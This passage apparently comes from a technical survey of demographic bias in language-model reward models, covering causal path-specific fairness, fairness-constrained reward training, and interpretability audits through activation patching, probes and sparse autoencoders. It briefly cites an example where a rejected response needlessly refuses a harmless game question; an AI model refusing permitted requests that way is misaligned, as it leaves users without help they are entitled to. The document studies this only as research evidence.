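Kilbertus and colleagues introduced two labels for variables on these paths, "resolving variable" and "proxy". The attribute may acceptably influence the decision through a resolving variable, and department choice might be one. A proxy should not influence the decision. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a later summary of the work, describes assigning the labels as a deliberate judgement about fairness.

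Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, define discrimination as the presence of effects along certain paths, and leave the choice of paths to domain experts. They fit a statistical model constrained to remove those effects. If the data do not identify an effect, as can happen with a recanting witness, they say removing it requires further assumptions.

When Nabi and Shpitser's method makes a prediction, it ignores a person's own values for every variable that an unfair path affects and averages over the possible values instead. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this can reduce accuracy. Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, tried to limit this loss by correcting each value. In the hedging example, Nabi and Shpitser's method would discard the woman's four hedges, while Chiappa's would replace them with the two she would have used as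 a man. This preserves the information that she is slightly cautious.

### A blood test and a dialect

Two cases show when it is easy to choose the paths and when it is not. In the first, a user asks a chatbot about a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 13 in men and below 12 in women, so the result suggests mild anaemia in a man but is normal for a woman. An invented reward model gives these scores:

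| Response | User is a woman | User is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, technical explanation | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Normal, simple explanation | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Mild anaemia, technical explanation | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Mild anaemia, simple explanation | 2.3 | 4.3 |

The reward model scores the correct diagnosis 2.0 higher than the wrong one for both sexes. Because the correct diagnosis depends on the user's sex, the model prefers different diagnoses for men and women. A rule that banned any use of sex would force it to prefer a wrong diagnosis for one of the two groups. A fairness rule should therefore allow the path from sex through the correct diagnosis to the score.

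The model also scores simple explanations 0.3 higher than technical ones for women, but technical ones 0.2 higher than simple ones for men. No medical fact justifies this difference, so the path from sex to the style of explanation should be forbidden. One can measure its effect by comparing responses that give the same diagnosis in different styles. Comparing only the technical "normal" response with the simple "anaemia" response would mix the effects of diagnosis and style.

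The second case is harder. Suppose a response scores 4.6 in White Mainstream English and 4.1 in African American Language, although both versions make the same claims. Suppose also that one of the reward model's activations tracks how correct a response seems. If setting that activation to its value from the White Mainstream English version raises the African American Language version's score to 4.6, the whole penalty passes through judged correctness.

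An auditor who calls judged correctness a resolving variable would report no discrimination, since a reward model is supposed to favour correct answers. An auditor who has the same measurements but calls judged correctness a proxy would report a penalty of 0.5.

The proxy label is more convincing in the dialect case. The blood-test diagnosis can be checked against a standard outside the reward model, but in the dialect case the facts are the same in both versions and only the model's assessment of them changes. Calling that assessment a resolving variable would treat it as fair when its fairness is what is being investigated.

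Which paths are unfair could depend on the task. If the prompt asks for a cover letter in formal business English, the response should follow the conventions of that style. Dialect could then reasonably lower the score through style, but not through a lower estimate of the response's factual accuracy. Labeling the paths as fair or unfair therefore requires splitting "correctness" into style and accuracy.

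Some disagreements about which paths are unfair would remain even if the paths were carefully separated. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people on the political left tend to attribute gaps between groups to outside circumstances, while people on the right tend to attribute them to individual behaviour. They would therefore see bias in different parts of the same causal diagram.

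### Labelling when an attribute is relevant

Drawing a causal diagram for every prompt is impractical. Demir and colleagues instead sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic difference should affect the answer.

| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice, in the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
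| Dependent | 379 | Use the attribute | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair counts as dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answer must list different people, if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The blood-test prompts would qualify. Even among the pairs from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, only 87 of 1,144 were dependent.

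Demir and colleagues developed a labelling policy with domain experts, and a language model applied it. They describe the labels as contestable moral claims and plan to release the prompts without the scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their judgements as the truth. The bonus that their reward model gave a response under its own prompt came only from invariant pairs, so whether that bonus is unwanted depends partly on these labels.

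The labels also apply to whole pairs, not to individual paths. The blood-test pair would be labeled dependent because the diagnosis should change, but that pair would also contain the preference for simpler explanations for women. Demir and colleagues partly account for this by also grading the tone of answers to dependent prompts.

They also used Difference Awareness, a 2025 benchmark by Angelina Wang and colleagues. It includes questions that call for equal treatment and questions where a real difference between groups supports different answers. A model that ignored demographic groups completely would do well only on the first kind, so the benchmark can detect a repair that makes a model ignore relevant group differences.

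In one experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on all three kinds of pair but applied their strongest bias correction only to the invariant ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the quality of answers to dependent prompts, as judged by other language models. The corrected training preserved that quality and improved answers to agnostic prompts. So it seems possible to discourage irrelevant uses of an attribute without losing the relevant ones, at least in a small language model and with labels that distinguish the two.

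### Fairness as a constraint on reward training

Choi and colleagues build constraints into reward training. Each preference pair is labeled with a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and an unrestricted attribute, such as age, that is allowed to matter. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice. Each constraint averages p differently and requires that average to be nearly equal across the sensitive groups.

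| Name of the constraint | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of p |
| Equalized odds | The average of p, calculated separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average of p within each level of the unrestricted attribute |

These constraints have the names of standard fairness criteria but different requirements. Demographic parity here compares how well the model agrees with human choices across groups, whereas it normally compares the decisions that groups receive. Equalized odds here separates cases by whether the model was right, instead of by the true outcome. The constraint called counterfactual fairness requires parity within categories such as age bands, and it uses no causal model, background factors or recomputed text.

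Differences between the sexes within age bands can still cancel out in the overall average. Suppose the average of p is 0.80 for girls and 0.70 for boys, but 0.60 for women and 0.70 for men. If every group is the same size, the overall average is 0.70 for both sexes. The model then satisfies the parity constraint exactly but violates the "counterfactual" one by 0.10 in each age band.

To enforce a constraint, Choi and colleagues add a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss and increase its weight while the averages remain too far apart. They compare every other group with one reference group instead of comparing all pairs. For nine combinations of gender and employment status, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 36.

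The reward models were trained on PRISM, a collection of preferences with information about the people who gave them, and tested on BBQ. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that there is not enough information. Bias scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Original language model | Parity constraint | Equalized odds constraint | "Counterfactual" constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
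| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by less than 1.4 percentage points for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 1.9 to 4.4 points for Phi-3. In another test, the reward models picked the best of ten generated answers to prompts that mention demographic groups. The chosen answers had 19% to 46% of the average toxicity of ordinary answers for Gemma, but at least 90% for Qwen and Phi-3.

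The BBQ comparison uses the original language model as its baseline, rather than a reward model trained on the same preferences without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary reward training. The differences between columns are better evidence that the constraints matter, since only the constraint varies between them.

### From a fair reward to a fair chatbot

Choi and colleagues also derive a limit on how unfair the trained language model, known as the policy, can become. Let Δ be the largest gap between groups in the probability of some kind of behaviour, and let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved the policy from the original model. Their bound is

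Δ(trained) ≤ Δ(original) + √(2D)

This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(D/2). A gap involves two groups, whose probabilities could move in opposite directions, so the limit doubles to 2√(D/2) = √(2D). If D is 0.02, the gap can grow by up to 0.2. If D is 0.5, the bound is 1, already the largest possible gap between two probabilities, so the bound is informative only for light training. It also holds for any reward model, fair or not, because it doesn't depend on the constraint.

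A further theorem states that the constrained reward model leads to a policy at least as fair as the one an unconstrained reward model would produce, apart from a small error term. The proof assumes that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model always produces a smaller gap in the policy, but a small invented example shows that this need not be true.

Suppose each group has two prompts, each prompt has two possible responses, and the original policy chooses between them equally often. Training with a penalty weight of 0.5 squares the odds that the reward model gives to the preferred response, so a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.84.

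| | Women's two prompts | Men's two prompts | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy trained on model 1 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Policy trained on model 2 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.99 and 0.69 | Less than 0.01 |

Reward model 1 satisfies the parity constraint perfectly but produces the less fair policy. Groups with equal average rewards can have different spreads, and training then changes their averages by different amounts. A developer who uses such a constraint should therefore also measure the gap between groups in the finished chatbot.

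### Why a fair score leaves the mechanism open

All three constraints apply to averages of the reward model's output. As with the FaRM repair, a network can satisfy them while still using gender, if the effects cancel out. It can also favour women on some prompts and men on others, as long as the averages match.

Testing a reward model for counterfactual fairness in its original sense also does not show whether the model uses a representation of gender. Women in the example hedge more, so the score r = 5 − 0.2X violates counterfactual fairness even though it ignores gender. The score r = 5 − 0.2X + 0.4N satisfies it, but only because the model uses the writer's stated gender.

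The paths in path-specific fairness connect variables such as sex, diagnosis and tone, rather than model components such as layers and attention heads. A fair path may be spread over many components, and one component may be part of both a fair path and an unfair one. In the blood-test example, the reward model could use a single activation representing the user's sex both to judge the diagnosis and to favor simple explanations. Deleting that activation would remove the unfair preference, but also the information the reward model needs to tell which diagnosis is correct.

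## Activation patching inside a reward model

If a reward model uses one activation for both a fair purpose and an unfair one, an auditor has to find that activation and measure its effect, and activation patching is the most direct way to do this. The results are easiest to interpret when the response stays fixed and the two prompts differ by a single demographic word, because any difference inside the network then comes from that word. Many of the tests by Demir and colleagues have this design.

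### The procedure, step by step

Suppose one prompt is "I am a black man. How should I start saving for retirement?" and the other replaces "black" with "white". The same response follows both.

1. Align the tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the other. "Black" and "white" are usually one token each, but "Lakisha" may take more tokens than "Emily". A researcher can choose names that take the same number of tokens, or match up the rest of the text by counting back from the end.
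2. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every attention layer and MLP at every position. Before the cue, the two runs are identical, because attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens.
3. Choose a site, meaning one part of the network at one or more positions, such as the output of attention layer 11 at the cue. Run the black prompt again, but replace the activation at that site with the one from the white prompt.
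4. Let the rest of the network proceed, and record how much the score changes.
5. Patch in the other direction, from the black prompt into the white one. The two directions give different answers when the site interacts with the rest of the network.
6. Repeat with many pairs of prompts and several responses to each, then report both the average and the spread.
7. Repeat everything with word swaps that have nothing to do with demographics.

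The last step matters because a patch transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that site. If the score changes, the site carries some effect of the word, but it may not represent race. Anderson and colleagues note that networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and are hard to isolate.

Swapping "left-handed" for "right-handed" tests whether the site responds to any description of a person, and swapping "a black car" for "a white car" tests whether it responds to the colour words themselves. A site that has a large effect for race and almost none for these swaps is a better candidate for a representation of race. Testing other cues is also useful because the ones Tonneau and colleagues compared were not interchangeable, so a site that matters for the word "black" may not matter for a name or a dialect.

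### Controls from a study of survey answers

Robbani's experiments with the language model Mistral-7B used several other useful controls. The model predicted how members of a group would answer survey questions. Robbani replaced the activations at the token that stated the group's identity with activations for another group, then measured whether the predictions moved towards that other group's real answers.

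| Control | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | Software errors, since nothing should change |
| Patch a random attention head or layer | The effect of replacing any activation at all |
| Patch in the same numbers in a shuffled order | The effect of disruption without meaningful content |
| Patch in activations from other groups | Whether the effect depends on the particular group |

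For combinations of race and religion, patching one attention head moved the predictions away from the other group's real answers. It did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs of groups. Shuffling the numbers in the patched activation changed the predictions about twice as much, but in no consistent direction. This suggests that the shift away from the real answers depended on the activation's content and was not just damage from replacing it. Activations from other groups had weaker effects in the same direction, and it is unclear whether the particular group mattered.

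In the same study, statistical significance depended on which results were counted as independent. Each test had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, or 240 results. When Robbani treated all 240 as independent and corrected for testing 32 layers, the best layer for race and religion looked highly significant (p = 0.0005). But results from the same pair tend to resemble one another. With the 12 pairs as the unit of analysis, no layer was significant (p = 0.12 for the best one). An audit that uses 12 pairs of names and 1,000 responses likewise has only 12 independent pieces of evidence about names.

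### Which score to read

Step 4 could use the score of a single response or the score difference between two responses to the same prompt. In this invented example, the researcher keeps both responses fixed and patches two sites, P and Q.

| Run | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black prompt | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| White prompt | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Black prompt, site P from the white run | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
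| Black prompt, site Q from the white run | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

P is the more important site when measured by the score of response 1, because it accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 change and Q accounts for 0.1. But P adds the same amount to every response under the white prompt, so it has no effect on the difference between the responses, and Q accounts for the entire change in that difference. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves constants like the one P adds undetermined.

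The choice of readout would matter for a real reward model. In tests by Demir and colleagues, a constant of this kind made up about three quarters of the change in score for responses written for the white prompt. Patching based on single scores would therefore mostly trace a constant that has no effect on GRPO training. The difference in score between two responses is the better readout for studying how the reward model shapes a chatbot, but the single score is appropriate if a developer compares scores across prompts.

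Score differences are also a better measure of a patch's effect than probabilities. If one response beats another by 6 points and a patch raises the lead to 7, the Bradley-Terry probability rises only from 0.998 to 0.999, even though the effect on the scores is large. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, had this problem with models that answer questions about pictures. Every layer seemed to have the same effect when they measured the probability of "yes". Differences between layers appeared only when they used the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds.

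### Why patching everything explains nothing

It is easy to find a site that accounts for the entire gap. The score depends only on the final activation, h, so replacing the black prompt's h with the white prompt's gives

r = w·h(white) + b = the score under the white prompt

The patch recovers 100% of the gap, whatever produced it. The earlier race model and class model would therefore both pass this test, although only one of them uses race. Replacing only the component of h along the reward direction, which is a single number, also changes the score by the full amount, because the readout uses only w·h.

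When the prompts differ in one token, replacing that token's embedding also recovers the full gap, because it turns one input into the other. Replacing the residual stream at every position after any one layer does the same, because later layers have no other input.

Patching a site is informative only if the site could have failed to carry the score gap. The residual stream at the cue's position must carry the whole effect before the first layer and none of it after the last, so patching it at either point is uninformative. Patching that position at each layer in between shows where the information moves to other positions, and patching individual attention heads can then show which heads move it.

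### Attribution compared with patching

Patching requires a new run for every site. Attribution takes less compute because it uses the recorded activations. It splits the score into what each attention layer and MLP adds along the reward direction, as in the table for the small invented model at the start. It ignores the rescaling before the readout.

Nadaf's *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, calculates both quantities. Nadaf tested it on ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses for each. Attribution scores tended to be higher near the end of the network. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs. In Skywork, the score difference along the reward direction did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers.

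Nadaf then patched all 64 attention layers and MLPs, one at a time, and compared their ranking by patching effect with their ranking by attribution. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| Pair of responses | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork, components with larger attributions tended to have smaller patching effects, while in ArmoRM the two were almost unrelated. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09) had the largest patching effects. For correctness, attention layers near the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

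Each correlation comes from only the first pair of responses in its category, so the whole comparison is based on six pairs of results. Patching every component took about 30 minutes per pair on a single high-end processor. None of the tests involved a demographic cue.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that other paths can compensate when a patch changes a late MLP. That cannot be the full explanation for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the readout follow it, and no later layer can compensate. Replacing its output at the final token should therefore change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses, yet Nadaf reports effects near zero for late MLPs.

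This may result from how the software aligns the responses. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the scored response is longer, its final token keeps its original activation, and the last MLP's output at other positions cannot affect the score. If the scored response is shorter, its final token receives an activation from the middle of the other response.

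In early layers, the same method replaces the activation for one word with that of an unrelated word. This could scramble the text, which might explain why one patch had an effect of 30.31 when helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 points on average. The negative correlations may therefore be partly an artefact. The fixed-response design avoids this problem because the paired texts line up everywhere except at the cue.

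Attribution can suggest which components to examine, but ruling one out requires patching it. An early attention head that copies a person's race to the final token could have almost no attribution and still be essential to a racial gap in scores.

### The nearest evidence on demographic cues

Two preprint searches on 6 December 2026 found no study that patches demographic cues in a text reward model. Work on the internals of reward models has focused on other biases. For example, *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models for biases related to length, uncertainty, answer position, flattery and the writing styles of particular language models.

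The closest experiments were done on models that generate text. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) patched activations between prompts that differed in a single identity word. The pairs included "White" and "Black" but also "good" and "bad", so the design has the kind of non-demographic comparison that a reward model audit would need.

Zhao and colleagues studied gender in eight models that take pictures and text. They asked questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", then reversed the gender. While a model processed the reversed question, they replaced one layer's activations with a blend of 40% from the original question and 60% from the reversed one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of the total effect rose from 33% at the first language layer to 65% at the last.

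These percentages don't show where the model stores gender. Replacing a language layer's complete output at every position recovers the whole gap at any layer, so differences between layers under a 40% blend may reflect how the later layers respond to blended outputs.

Zhao and colleagues report that image layers accounted for about a third of the effect. This result is harder to explain, because LLaVA-1.5 encodes the picture separately from the question. Reversing the gender in the question should therefore leave the image activations unchanged, and replacing them should have no effect.

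They also tested whether the layers with the largest patching effects were the best places to reduce bias. Across six layers of one model, the correlation between patching effect and bias reduction was only 0.33, and intervening at the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the bias. Six layers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result at that layer shows that a large patching effect does not guarantee that intervening there will reduce bias much.

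*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studies translation from English into languages that mark grammatical gender. The sentences came in pairs, such as "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room" and the same sentence with "she". The researchers ranked attention heads by how much attention they gave to the pronoun, then set the outputs of up to 20 of the top heads to zero. This is ablation rather than patching, because the replacement values do not come from another text.

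The ablation made the models less likely to choose correct feminine forms but hardly affected masculine ones. The control was removing the same number of random heads. One model, TowerPlus, chose masculine forms about 90% of the time when the pronoun was "they", although it was the best at following "he" and "she". Manna and colleagues suggest that the heads override a masculine default when the sentence refers to a woman.

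A reward model could have a similar asymmetry, scoring for men by default and using a few components to adjust the score for women. Step 5 of the procedure would help reveal this, because patching from "she" to "he" might then have a different effect from patching the other way. The translation experiment is evidence that the model used gender, but not that it used gender unfairly, because a correct translation required it.

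### Interactions between two sites

Suppose a researcher uses activation patching to identify two suspicious attention heads in a reward model. Head A, in an early layer, copies the demographic cue, and head B, in a later layer, responds to tone. If a developer changes A, B may no longer have the effect that the researcher measured.

Patching one site at a time generally can't answer this. Let a and b be the outputs of the two heads, both 0 in the original run. B depends partly on A, so patching A to 1 makes B recompute to 0.5. Consider two invented reward models:

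Model 1: r = 4 + 0.2a + 0.3b

Model 2: r = 4 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.4a(b − 0.5a)

| Intervention | a | b | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 1 | 0.5 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Patch A and hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 4.50 | 4.70 |

The first three rows are the same for both models because the extra term in model 2 is zero whenever a is 0 or B takes the value it would recompute to. Larger or smaller patches to either head alone would not distinguish the models, because they always satisfy one of those conditions.

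Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a test that adds the last two rows. Writing Y(a, b) for the score, they calculate

T = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

For model 1, T = 4.5 − 4.2 − 4.3 + 4.0 = 0, because B adds 0.3 whether or not A has changed. For model 2, T = 4.7 − 4.0 − 4.3 + 4.0 = 0.4, because B adds 0.3 when A has its original output but 0.7 once A has changed.

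Patching B in both directions can also show that its effect depends on the cue. But switching prompts changes the network's other activations as well as A. The four-point test shows whether A itself causes the dependence.

### How much single-site patching can miss

Kadu and colleagues calculated how many possible interactions remain hidden in an idealised case where each site's output depends linearly on earlier sites, as B depends on A above. They considered every formula for the score that uses powers and products up to the third degree.

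With two sites, such a formula has 10 coefficients. Patching A moves a and b along one line, and patching B moves them along another. Along each line, the score is a cubic curve, which takes four numbers to describe. The two curves share a starting point, so the experiments determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave 3 of the 10 (30%) undetermined. With five sites, the formula has 56 coefficients, and the experiments determine only 16 quantities, leaving 40 (71.4%) undetermined.

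The 30% and 71.4% figures are shares of possible formulas, so patching may miss a different share of the real interactions in a network. The result also depends on how the sites are connected. If the connection passes through a softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, single-site patching can in principle detect every interaction of this kind.

Real networks don't match the idealised case exactly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, each with a pair of attention layers. Single-site patching always detected at least a trace of any interaction in the class they tested. However, in 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction most likely to stay hidden was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together than when they patched one. Single-site patching would therefore usually provide only weak evidence about that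 interaction.

They also applied the four-point test to the task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the name that appears only once. They changed an earlier head that helps suppress the repeated name, then measured how much a name mover head's effect changed. In the typical run, the average change was 2.62% of the effect's usual size and the largest was 17.4%. The changes were also small in a second experiment with 24 new sentences, but comparisons with unrelated heads were inconclusive.

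This result and the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found for name movers can both be true, because many small interactions can add up to a large one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each name mover interacts with the entire rest of the network. Kadu and colleagues measured its interaction with a single earlier head, and fixed the name mover's output so that the earlier head could not alter it.

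A formula fitted to the single-site results cannot replace the extra patches. When Kadu and colleagues fitted one, its typical error in predicting T was 7.45, compared with 0.010 for guessing that T was zero. The extra patches require only two more runs for each combination of values, so an auditor could run them for a short list of suspicious sites in a reward model.

### Activations outside the normal range

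A patch can also put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two numbers whose normal values fill a circle of radius 1. One text gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A patch that takes the first number from one text and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough patches of this kind will leave the normal range for almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the numbers being patched. They also found abnormal activations in practice with three common intervention methods.

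A patch that moves activations outside their normal range is sometimes harmless. If it changes the final activation only in directions orthogonal to the reward direction, the score stays the same. In other cases, the patch can trigger a computation that never occurs with ordinary texts.

Suppose that activation m is 1 for a text about a man, activation f is 1 for a text about a woman, and both are otherwise 0. An invented reward model calculates

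r = 4 − 0.4 × max(0, m + f − 1)

The model scores both texts at 4.0, so there is no gap to explain. But copying m from the man's text into the woman's makes both activations 1, and the score drops to 3.6. It would be wrong to conclude from this drop that the model penalises text about men. However, a text about a married couple might naturally make both activations 1, and the model would penalise that text. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that whether an abnormal activation is a problem depends on what the researcher claims to have shown.

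Researchers can check how unusual a patched activation is, but the available checks have weaknesses. Nadaf's library measures how far the patched activation is from the activations of ordinary texts. If the distance is large, the library classifies the patch as harmless when the score barely changes and as harmful when the score changes a lot. But Grant and colleagues show that an abnormal activation can alter behaviour that the experiment does not measure, so a small effect on one score does not prove that the patch is harmless.

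Zhao and colleagues reported that their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction, and took this as evidence that the activations stayed in the normal range. This is weak evidence because activations for different texts can point in similar directions anyway. In Mistral-7B, Robbani found similarities above 0.91 between all combinations of race and religion in one test.

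Exaggerating a patch increases the risk of putting the model in an unnatural state. Robbani moved activations five times the distance to the other group's values, hoping for a stronger effect, but the predictions moved away from that group's real answers in all three types of identity tested. Replacing a head's whole output with its output on a closely matched prompt is safer because that output occurs naturally, although its combination with the rest of the network may not. An ordinary text that produces similar activations throughout the later layers could provide further support. If its score changes in the same way as the patched score, an unnatural state is a much less likely explanation.

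## Finding the internal representation of race or gender

Patching can show that a site in a reward model affects a score gap, but the site might carry social class or the familiarity of a name instead of race. Researchers have three main ways to argue that an internal pattern represents a particular attribute.

| Method | How researchers find the pattern | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
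| Probe | Train a classifier to predict the attribute from activations | The activations contain enough information to recover the attribute |
| Sparse autoencoder | Break activations into recurring patterns, then label each one from examples | The pattern recurs in texts that fit the label |
| Distributed alignment search | Train a subspace until swapping its contents reproduces a chosen change in output | The swap can produce that change |

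A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few chosen directions. Combining two non-parallel directions, for example, gives a two-dimensional plane, like a tabletop in a three-dimensional room.

### Probes and average differences

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts one group if the sum exceeds a threshold. It can predict the group accurately even if the network never uses the attribute.

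A probe can also succeed by memorising the label of each training name. If each of 400 names produces one activation of 2,048 numbers, a linear probe can separate the names into almost any two groups, including a random split. Researchers therefore test probes on names held out of training, or compare them with probes trained on arbitrary labels.

An even simpler method is to subtract one group's average activation from another's. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for language models that make hiring decisions. They rescaled the difference between the average activations for invented scenarios about Black people and about White people, and treated the result as a race direction. They found a gender direction in the same way. The calculation doesn't use the model's decisions, so it cannot select a direction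 merely because changing it has a large effect on them.

The directions generalized to real résumés. Before the intervention, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. When Karvonen and Marks moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along these directions, the differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

The same edit reduced bias when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, but they regard the edit's success as their strongest evidence that the models inferred race. However, if the original scenarios also suggested differences in class, the average difference used as the race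 direction would include class too. The result shows that the two kinds of cue have something in common inside the network, but it might not be race alone.

### Sparse autoencoder features in reward models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. It is trained to make the sum match the original activation as closely as possible, and nobody has to specify the features in advance.

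Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this method to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. To find the ones related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation over preferred responses, h⁺, with its total over rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top-ranked features and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that received the highest rating. One of them, feature 5999, is labeled "avoiding harmful stereotypes". In one of its examples, a user asks for a dialogue that depicts all Koreans as addicted to video games, and the preferred response declines.

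Feature 5999 seems to respond to discussion of stereotypes and inclusion, and it might not activate when a response merely comes from someone named Lakisha. An auditor should therefore not treat it as a representation of race.

A feature's description can reveal little about its role, as two other labels in the same study show. The top-ranked feature was more active in preferred responses, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. Feature 11702 was more active in rejected responses, although GPT-4o and a human both described it as being about avoiding harm. In one of its examples, a user asks for tips on a move in the game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response needlessly refuses. The feature may therefore track cautious language, which annotators like in some conversations and dislike in others.

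GPT-4o and human raters gave the same safety rating to more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features. Because both read the same example texts, their agreement shows that the ratings fit the examples but doesn't show that the examples reveal what the features do.

Shi and colleagues tested whether feature 3389 affects the score by multiplying its activation by five. GPT-4o had labeled this feature as related to refusing harmful requests. The scores of preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons but only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chats. This is good evidence that the reward model uses the feature, at least when researchers amplify it. It is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because any feature that is active in safety conversations and raises the score would give the same result.

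Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, in which the connection between features and score is exact. They discarded the upper half of a language model and calculated the score directly from the sparse features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. No later layer can compensate for a change, so removing a feature changes the sum by the amount that feature contributed. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3, so this transparency did not obviously reduce accuracy.

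The labels are still uncertain. GPT-4o named one SARM feature "ethical considerations", but the feature's three example texts include the polite closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed. Under the scoring formula, a feature's weight affects a score only where the feature is active, so the experiment shows which texts activate the feature. People still have to decide what those texts have in common.

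Neither study looked for a feature that represents a person's race or gender. A researcher looking for one could check a label such as "Black identity" with the controls used in patching, which are several cues and some unrelated word swaps.

### When the contrast contains something else

Searching for features that separate two sets of texts will find any difference between the sets, including unintended ones. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues studied this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. They selected the texts by reward and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for them, but did not examine a reward model's activations.

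The features that best distinguished the two sets formed clean clusters, scoring 0.79 on a standard measure of separation where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap. However, these features may reflect wording, format or length rather than good reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward texts were also much longer. A simple classifier that used only word patterns told the sets apart well, and one that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section did fairly well.

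Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the answer was complete. The 0.79 was also inflated, because they measured separation only on features they had chosen for separating the sets. With all 16,384 features, it was 0.005. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced no features that passed the same threshold.

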